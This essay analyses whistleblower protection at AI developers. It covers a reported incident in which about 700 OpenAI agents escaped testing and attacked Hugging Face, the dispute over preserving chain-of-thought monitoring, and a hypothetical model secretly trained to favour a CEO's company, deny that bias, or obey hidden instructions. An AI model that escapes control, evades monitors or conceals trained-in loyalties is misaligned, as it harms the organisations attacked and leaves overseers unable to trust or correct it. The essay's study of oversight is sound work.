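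Hugging Face, the victim, brought the attack to light when it disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. By its own account, OpenAI learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack days later. This account appears in the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the lawsuit the state later brought over the attack.

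OpenAI's disclosure mattered because the company could have said less about its own role, but Hugging Face already had evidence of the break-in and no reason to hide it. The Wirecard case ended similarly, when banks outside the company's control denied holding its money. If the agents had done something that no outsider noticed, the public would have depended much more on OpenAI, or on someone inside it, to report it.

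Outside evaluators then helped establish the size of the incident. OpenAI let staff from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, and a Redwood Research employee working for METR spend six days in its offices, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. METR published a detailed report in late August. About 700 agents had taken part in the attack.

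OpenAI's researchers also read the agents' written reasoning and helped METR. One of them, Tomek Korbak, who was METR's main technical contact, later said he had warned colleagues that METR might not get enough access. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing the company's intellectual property, and OpenAI allowed only a limited inquiry. Its leaders therefore decided how much the investigators could see, although METR could publish what it found.

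### Jacob Coxon resigns from Anthropic

METR's report alarmed Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher at Anthropic. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He said both companies were racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, and "gambling with our lives". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026).

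He had worked at OpenAI from 2023 until July 2026, according to International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction*. He had therefore spent only about two months at Anthropic, and most of his insider experience came from OpenAI. He specialised in pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and had not been a prominent safety advocate.

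Some people called Coxon a whistleblower, but he rejected the label. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile, reported that he believed he had revealed no company secrets and had only said in public what AI researchers discussed in private. Unlike Cheung and Gill, who supplied evidence that outsiders did not have, Coxon offered a judgement about the future that nobody could check against laboratory records or bank statements. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, admired his courage but disputed his forecast.

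Other critics saw the resignation as part of a coordinated campaign for regulation that would help the largest AI companies. Coxon said he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and people in AI safety, who quickly spread his message. This may explain some of the publicity.

Anthropic's leaders did not attack Coxon. Amodei said he agreed with him more than he disagreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at more than 10%, though he thought current models posed a relatively low risk.

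It is encouraging that a senior employee could say this under his own name. But Anthropic's founders had been warning about catastrophic risks for years, so he was largely agreeing with them. Accusing an executive of deceiving the board would be a much harder test of whether employees can speak freely.

Within days, Amodei and Altman both endorsed slowing the most advanced AI research. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reported that the speaker of New York's city council had invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October. His resignation drew much attention, but its effect on the companies' plans is less clear. As Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's October prospectus, the company would let outside evaluators in but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too.

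### The dispute over monitoring AI reasoning

Three OpenAI researchers were worried about losing the ability to read models' chains of thought, which had helped explain the Hugging Face attack. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that many AI models write out before they answer. If an agent writes that it intends to get around a security control, a person or another program may notice and stop it. A model that did more of its reasoning internally might be more capable, but there would be less written reasoning to check.

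Korbak and Mikita Balesni had led a 2025 paper arguing that AI companies should preserve this record, and Jasmine Wang was a co-author. In summer 2026 Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI discussion channel that included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. By August, Balesni and colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he said he discussed with a board member and a senior executive.

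On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the report "confused", though he too worried about a race to build AI that nobody could monitor. OpenAI began investigating the suspected leak.

### OpenAI's reasons for dismissing three researchers

OpenAI suspected that Korbak, Balesni and Wang had passed details of its model designs to Greenblatt. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some had used disappearing messages on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to talk to him. About a week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dated the dismissals to 1 October.

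OpenAI said it had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal for this work, but that Signal was not the only reason it dismissed the researchers. The newspaper's account appeared in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

On 9 October OpenAI's research leaders published a longer defence, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust beyond what the researchers had described. They denied that OpenAI had fired the three for raising concerns or speaking out, and said it had never fired anyone for raising concerns. They wrote that staff debated safety every day and that the company was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes.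 They agreed that the industry should preserve the ability to monitor its models, and said OpenAI was completing contracts with outside safety assessors.

### The researchers' account

All three denied giving confidential information to anyone outside the company or being the source of The Information's article. Greenblatt also denied being the source. In an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety bodies, the three said they had acted within the company's working norms. They said they had dealt with outsiders "in coordination and discussion with board members and the C-suite" (the top executives), according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

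Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI gave no details and put nothing in writing, he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents were thinking.

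Balesni said OpenAI told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He said the company had authorised him to discuss his proposal with Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets before sharing it. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reported that he believed OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

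Wang said OpenAI gave her a different reason, that she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She said she had asked the company to remove her access almost a year earlier, but it had not. In September she opened a sensitive email by mistake, reported it immediately and did not share its contents. OpenAI's spokeswoman later said the company had no problem with the access itself, which leaves it unclear what Wang had done wrong.

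### Whether the dismissals were retaliation

Both sides accept that the researchers raised concerns and that Korbak and Balesni used Signal to talk to Greenblatt. They disagree about whether anyone passed on confidential information and whether OpenAI had authorised the conversations. Part of the confusion may come from Greenblatt's position. METR had hired him to help interpret the records of the Hugging Face attack, so Korbak had to work with him, but OpenAI's investigators suspected him of leaking its designs.

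The disappearing messages make the dispute harder to resolve. Korbak called them a basic security practice, and Sutskever had used a similar precaution in 2023. But OpenAI could reasonably worry about messages with an outsider that it could not check. The researchers have also lost records that might have cleared them. OpenAI has not published details of the breach it says it found.

Even if the researchers broke a rule, their concerns could have contributed to their dismissal. It would help to know whether OpenAI dismissed other employees who had done the same things but had not criticised its plans. Earlier, in April 2024, the company dismissed the safety researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He had also sent the board a memo criticising OpenAI's security. Two similar cases could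 mean that OpenAI uses confidentiality rules against critics, or that it enforces them strictly against everyone.

The available evidence doesn't fully support either side. The timing and the vague explanations give outsiders reason to suspect retaliation, but the news report about Astra gave OpenAI a real reason to look for a leak. If OpenAI released the documents, I would give them more weight than either side's public statements.

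Korbak said former colleagues had told him they were now afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outsiders. He has an interest in saying so, but the fear would be reasonable. Employees who don't know which conversation led to three people losing their jobs may decide to avoid all such conversations.

Anthropic set clearer limits when it faced a similar problem. It agreed to give METR staff access much like an employee's, and told its own workers to share information with them except in certain categories, including model designs. The exception for model designs suggests that OpenAI's wish to protect its own was not unusual. But employees who know which subjects are off limits can discuss the others with less fear.

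### California sues OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. He alleges that they misled the public about their safeguards and that their testing endangered the public. In the complaint, he blames the Hugging Face attack on a culture that put growth and rapid development ahead of safety. No court has ruled on these claims.

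Bonta says OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that these were incidents OpenAI had reported, not 80 confirmed attacks on other organisations. Bonta also accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas largely with public material and redacted messages.

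The complaint's introduction quotes current and former OpenAI employees who warned that humans could soon lose control of AI, with catastrophic results. This general warning about the technology's direction does not show that anyone told managers about a flaw in the test environment before the attack.

Bonta alleges that in the preceding weeks OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. If employees reported signs and managers ignored them, the case would resemble Boeing's, where colleagues discounted engineers' questions about a single sensor. If nobody noticed the signs, better protection for whistleblowers would not have helped, because nobody would have had a warning to pass on.

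Florida's attorney general had made a more direct accusation in June, when he sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT and alleged that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings, as Fortune (2026) reported. That case concerns harm to the chatbot's users, not agents escaping from tests. In response to lawsuits by several states over ChatGPT, OpenAI said it had built protections for children and would keep improving the model.

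OpenAI had called the Hugging Face attack a "warning shot" and promised stronger controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Responding to Bonta's lawsuit, OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the company had made an "extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem. He said the state seemed to be singling out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

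He has a point, since Anthropic's models had also gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. But other companies' failures are not evidence of whether OpenAI told the public the truth about its safeguards. If the case proceeds, the state's lawyers can demand internal messages from the weeks before the attack, which may show whether an employee had noticed the escapes and told a manager.

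## Whether existing channels would reach misconduct by an AI developer's leaders

California's attorney general can use his lawsuit to demand OpenAI's internal messages. An employee who suspected an AI company's leaders of misconduct that the attorney general was not already investigating would need a safe way to tell him or someone else with the power to demand evidence. California passed a law in September 2025 partly to provide one.

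### Who can report what under SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may not punish a "covered employee" for reporting certain dangers and violations, or use a contract to prevent the report. The term covers only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". That probably includes a researcher on a safety team, but not an engineer who prepares training data or an accountant who notices a strange payment.

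A covered employee can report a specific and substantial danger to the public, but only if it results from what the act calls a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do the harm in a particular way:

- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
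- by carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- by evading the control of its developer or user.

A fall in share value does not count as damage, so a fraud on investors like the one at Theranos would not meet the definition, no matter how much the investors lost.

The employee can also report a violation of the act itself. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and comply with it, and they may not make materially misleading statements about their compliance or about catastrophic risk. An employee therefore does not have to predict 50 deaths to report that the company skipped a test it had promised to run.

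SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or another covered employee with the authority to investigate. It does not protect reports to journalists or outside evaluators. Employees who are not "covered" must rely on an older section of California's labour code, which protects reports of illegal conduct. They would be protected if they reported that the company had violated SB 53, but not if they warned about a danger that broke no law.

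If the company dismisses a covered employee, she has to show that her report contributed to the decision. The company then has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. She can also ask a court for a temporary order while the case continues, and the judge has to consider how the dismissal might frighten her colleagues. Such an order could help a good deal, since these cases can be slow. John Barnett's case against Boeing was still unresolved after seven years.

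The narrow definition of danger limits who benefits. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, described a senior safety executive whom OpenAI dismissed in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. The rule on proof would suit such a dispute. But harm to children from a chatbot usually builds up over many conversations, so it would be hard to describe as a single incident with 50 victims.

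### The anonymous channel and the accused executive

Large frontier developers must also let covered employees report anonymously inside the company, and must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation. At least once a quarter, the company must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, but it does not have to share them with an officer or director whom an employee has accused of wrongdoing.

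The exception addresses a real problem, as Tyler Shultz found when he complained to Elizabeth Holmes. But it applies only if the employee makes an accusation. A careful engineer who finds something suspicious but doesn't know who ordered it may describe only what she found. The company would then share her report with all its officers, including a chief executive who had ordered it.

SB 53 also leaves the company to decide who investigates. The chief executive might not receive the quarterly summary, but the general counsel who writes it may report to him and owe her job to him. The act would not prevent an executive from taking over the inquiry, as Jan Marsalek did at Wirecard.

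### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's AI Act extends the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the act. The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises the developers of the largest general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a developer can use it anonymously and exchange messages with officials afterwards.

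The directive protects more people than SB 53 does, including contractors and former staff. It also protects people who go to the press in some circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed to act in time. But it works through the employment laws of EU countries. An engineer in San Francisco could send the AI Office a report, but if she were fired for it, she would probably struggle to use European law to get her job back.

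New York and Illinois also have safety laws for frontier developers. New York's, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027. The state's general labour law might be more useful to a New York employee. It protects reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, even if nothing illegal has happened. Most other states protect only reports of illegal conduct, according to Sayidali and colleagues.

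### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) on 15 May 2025 with senators from both parties. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors of AI companies. Luskin (2025), in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, explains that they could report a breach of federal law, or a company's inadequate response to a specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. The bill sets no minimum number of deaths for such a danger. Workers could report to their supervisors, Congress, the attorney general and most federal regulators. A company that retaliated might have to reinstate them and pay double their lost wages, and it could not use an employment contract or an arbitration clause to take these rights away.

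Luskin mainly criticized the bill for not covering a company's failure to follow its own safety rules. California law now covers many such failures, so the two would complement each other.

In late September 2026, Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). A single senator can block a bill under that procedure. KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) described objections from both parties to a series of bills that week. Belmore's *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection* (2026) reported that a Republican objection stopped Senator Mark Warner's separate AI safety bill at about the same time.

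Grassley and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not finished by the start of December. If the protections don't pass that way, someone will have to reintroduce them in the new Congress in January, when Democrats will control both chambers. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that Bernie Sanders was expected to chair the Senate committee that handles the whistleblower bill.

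Anthropic has privately shared a draft bill with members of Congress. The bill would require developers to protect whistleblowers, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), but outsiders can't judge how strong that protection would be until the wording is public. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

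A House bill, the FRONTIER Act, raises the same difficulty. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) described a section that would stop states from imposing duties on developers in those three areas. This would weaken SB 53's whistleblower chapter even if Congress left the chapter alone, because employees would have fewer violations to report. Lori Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed in November to let stricter state laws stand.

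### What the companies offer their staff

SB 53 sets a minimum standard for internal reporting procedures at the largest developers, some of which had procedures before it passed. OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline in 2024. In its 2024 safety policy, Anthropic promised staff a way to report anonymously to the executive in charge of that policy, and a way to reach the board if the complaint concerned that executive. It made no similar promise for complaints about the chief executive, Dario Amodei. A report about him would have gone first to a close colleague, because the executive in charge of the policy was Jared Kaplan, one of his co-founders.

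Staff at listed companies, such as Meta, Alphabet and now Anthropic, can also use the audit committee channel that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act requires for accounting complaints, but a concern about how someone trained a model may have little to do with accounting.

The companies differ more in whether outsiders check them. Amodei promised in September 2026 to give outside evaluators access to Anthropic's systems from within the company, and Sam Altman said OpenAI would do the same. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay but announced no such commitment, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Later that month the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, the company that includes xAI, signed an accord with President Trump that commits them to independent external auditors and an independent committee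 to review the auditors' findings. The accord is voluntary, so a company could drop the auditors without breaking a law.

Lau and colleagues also cited a New York Times report, published on the day of the signing, that OpenAI staff had warned internally of poor supervision of model tests and that executives had dismissed the warnings to avoid delaying releases. If the report is right, the company's hotline and its board's safety committee were not enough to make executives act on the warnings.

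### An engineer finds a hidden bias

Suppose an engineer at a large developer in California notices that its new model often recommends a cloud company, in which the developer's chief executive privately owns a stake. She asks the model to choose between that company and an equally good rival 1,000 times, varying the order of the names. A neutral model should choose each about 500 times, and between about 470 and 530 times in 95% of such tests. This model chooses the company part-owned by the chief executive 620 times.

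The bias is real, but it might be unintended, because the model may have learned it from articles that praised the company. Then she finds a restricted folder of training examples that reward the model for favouring the company and for denying that it does so when a user asks. Someone trained the model this way on purpose, and she doesn't know who, although she can guess who benefited.

| Channel | What the report would have to concern | Who can demand evidence |
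|---|---|---|
| Company hotline | A catastrophic risk or a violation of SB 53, for the act's protection | The company's investigators, if its leaders let them |
| A director | No fixed limit | The board, through staff or an outside firm |
| California's attorney general | A violation of law, or a catastrophic risk if she is a covered employee | The attorney general, by subpoena |
| EU AI Office | A breach of the AI Act | The AI Office, which can request documents and access to the model |
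| SEC | A violation of securities law | The SEC, by subpoena |
| Journalist | No limit, but little legal protection | Nobody |
| Outside evaluator | Whatever the company has agreed to let it examine | Nobody, beyond that agreement |

SB 53 may not protect her if she reports to the hotline, the obvious place to start. She is probably not a covered employee if she works on training data rather than safety, and steering customers to a cloud company is not a catastrophic risk. If the company's published safety framework promised to check its models for hidden objectives, her best argument is that the company broke that promise or lied about it.

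Her report would be hard to keep anonymous. If the company's records show that five people opened the folder that month, an investigator has five suspects, perhaps only one of whom ran 1,000 tests on cloud companies. She could wait, or she could describe only the test results, which anyone with access to the model could have produced. But a report limited to the results would omit the evidence that someone acted deliberately.

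A director could act without deciding whether SB 53 covers a whistleblower's report, because directors are supposed to stop the use of company property for secret private gain. At Anthropic, the whistleblower could go to a director elected by the trust, and at Google DeepMind she could go to Alphabet's board. At Meta or xAI, the directors would depend on the man she was accusing. Even a board that believed her would need someone to read the training records, and most people who could read them work for the chief executive. George Shultz had the same problem as a director of Theranos.

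The attorney general is more useful to her than a newspaper because he can demand the folder. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law, so the company could not get hers through a records request. But if he subpoenaed one named folder, the company could identify her almost as easily as if he had named her. Requesting all the training data from several months would protect her better, though it would take longer to search. If the company broke its framework, he could recover at most $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company of this size.

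The SEC might investigate if the company had told investors that its model was impartial. If the company had sold the model to a federal agency on a false promise of neutrality, the engineer might have a claim under the False Claims Act. Securities law and the False Claims Act both offer awards to whistleblowers, and neither requires her to work in safety. But they cover only deception of investors or the government, and a company that had made no claim about neutrality might not have deceived either.

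The federal whistleblower bill would improve her position. It is not limited to safety staff, and it would cover reports of any breach of federal law, including fraud, in developing a model. If no law had been broken, she would need to show a danger to public safety, public health or national security, which would be hard to do for a biased recommendation of a cloud company.

A journalist could publish the whistleblower's story without waiting for an official to accept the case. Others could repeat her test on the public model, just as reporters could telephone the clients on Wirecard's list. The company would probably say that the bias was an accident, correct it in the next version and look for the source of the leak. An outside evaluator with access to the training data could check whether it was an accident. But SB 53 does not protect her for what she tells an evaluator, and OpenAI dismissed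 three researchers in 2026 after a dispute over this kind of conversation.

Suppose instead that the hidden training made the model obey secret instructions from the chief executive while it was running part of a bank or an army. The danger would be far greater and would fit SB 53 more easily, because a model that secretly obeys someone else is arguably evading its user's control. But protection would be weakest for some of the worst misconduct, because the act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, and the act does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a company's federal contract. If the work was classified, she also could not safely describe it to a state official.

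### How far the corporate cases apply

Outsiders depend on insiders at AI developers at least as much as they did at Theranos. *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* (Cortese, Hong and Lin, 2025) describes a Microsoft engineer who told the company's board and the Federal Trade Commission in 2024 that its image generator was producing violent content. Microsoft allegedly kept marketing the product without significant changes. Outsiders could check that complaint by typing requests into the image generator, but they could not have found the engineer's folder of training examples.

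Equity gives AI companies more power over their staff than Theranos had over Erika Cheung. Sayidali and colleagues put the OpenAI equity that Daniel Kokotajlo risked at nearly $2 million. OpenAI has dropped the contract terms that threatened it, but dismissed employees still lose their unvested shares. Leaders of AI companies can also choose who investigates a complaint, and that power was enough to defeat Pav Gill's complaint at Wirecard.

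The AI case differs most from Wirecard and Theranos in how hard it would be to prove. The dispute over Wirecard ended when banks said the money wasn't there, and Theranos's machines failed on samples whose true values the staff already knew. But no one knows how often a model should recommend a company, so even a result of 620 in 1,000 could have an innocent explanation. If someone deleted the folder after training, the model would keep its bias but the best evidence of intent would be gone, and investigators would need emails or a confession.

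Much of what worries AI employees is also legal, or may be. A developer could openly train its model to prefer its own products, just as shops promote their own brands. The conduct in the hypothetical is wrong mainly because of the secrecy and the private benefit. Racing to build a dangerous system is not fraud. An insider who objects to it is asking officials to share her judgement about a risk, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic, and officials can't settle that kind of disagreement with a subpoena.

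Trade secrets are a more serious obstacle than they were at Theranos. The design of a leading AI model is worth a great deal to competitors and foreign governments, so a company has good reason to restrict access to it and investigate leaks. But these restrictions reduce the number of potential witnesses. John Carreyrou could compare the accounts of a laboratory director and two junior employees. If only three people worked on a hidden training project, and all three agreed to it, a reporter might have nobody to interview.

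AI researchers are in demand at other companies, which gives them one advantage over Cheung and Barnett. Dismissal hurts them less, and a developer that mistreats them may lose their colleagues too. But a good job offer makes it easy to leave without reporting anything, and employees can use the same bargaining power to protect a leader, as OpenAI's employees did in 2023.

On balance, the corporate cases are a good guide to what leaders might do with a report they receive, but they don't reliably indicate how often an insider would have proof.

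### Reports that go straight to a regulator

An employee who writes to a regulator bypasses the company's managers. SB 53 and the federal bill both allow this, and Congress could go further by creating one office to receive all such reports, with staff who understand how companies train models. But regulators' past conduct gives strong reason to doubt that they would handle these reports properly. New York's health department took no visible action on Shultz's anonymous complaint, and BaFin pursued the journalists reporting on Wirecard. A federal agency might also be reluctant to investigate a company whose leaders are close to the president.

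Letting employees report to several recipients would reduce this danger. An elected state attorney general does not answer to the White House, and California's has already sued OpenAI. Starting in 2027, SB 53 also requires him to produce an annual report, without names or secrets, on the employee reports he reviews. If one shows that employees sent 40 reports and he investigated two, legislators could at least ask why. A federal law that overrode state laws would remove much of this benefit unless it left the states' whistleblower channels in place.

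### Outside evaluators with access

California passed two further laws in September 2026, SB 813 to certify independent AI evaluators and AB 1405 to register AI auditors. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to undergo review by independent verification organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Anthropic's draft bill would require evaluators to tell the Department of Commerce within 72 hours of finding an imminent risk of a kind the bill lists. Evaluators can read training records that a director would not understand, and an employee might find it easier to talk to someone already on site.

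However, outside auditors approved Enron's and Wirecard's accounts for years. An evaluator that wants to keep a client may avoid awkward questions. It may also see only what the client allows. OpenAI, for example, restricted METR's inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. An evaluator hired to test whether a model can help build a biological weapon may also never check the model for bias towards the chief executive.

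Certification could help make evaluators competent, but it wouldn't make them less dependent on the client. To reduce that dependence, someone other than the chief executive, such as a regulator or Anthropic's trust, would have to choose the evaluator. Legislators could also add certified evaluators to the people whom SB 53 lets employees contact. This small change would have given Tomek Korbak a much clearer legal position when he talked to METR, if he counted as a covered employee. The company could still ask the evaluator to keep its designs secret.

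### Awards

The federal whistleblower bill offers protection but no awards. Luskin explains that Congress usually creates awards only when it has also set standards for an industry, since an award is normally a share of the penalties for breaking those standards. California's penalties are too small to support a useful award programme. If the state paid a whistleblower 30% of the maximum penalty of $1 million, the employee would receive $300,000, less than a sixth of what Kokotajlo risked.

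Larger penalties would change this. The Great American AI Act, a House draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act, included fines of up to $1 million a day, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). A 100-day violation could then cost a company $100 million, and a 10% share would be $10 million.

Evidence from the False Claims Act gives little support to the worry that awards invite false claims. A more serious problem at AI companies is that awards depend on a penalty for breaking the law. An employee who prevented a catastrophe by reporting a legal but dangerous plan would get nothing. A fund that replaced some of her lost income and equity might suit her better, because officials could pay her whenever a report was honest and useful. They would have to decide what counts as useful, and companies would probably object to paying for the fund.

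### Inspections that do not depend on a report

Under the draft Great American AI Act, outside auditors would examine the largest developers twice a year, whether or not anyone had complained. Because a developer would expect these audits, they would give some cover to an employee who had spoken to the auditors, as in the model by Chassang and Padró i Miquel.

Routine inspections are expensive and can miss important evidence. The inspector who visited Theranos in 2013 never saw the room with the Edisons, and there is far more to search in an AI developer's training records than in a laboratory. More inspectors would also mean more people with access to valuable designs. These are reasons to combine routine visits with reports from insiders, who can tell the inspectors where to look. The fixed schedule makes an insider harder to identify, but only if the inspectors request the same broad set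 of records at every visit. It would not protect the engineer if they asked for her folder only after she had written to them.
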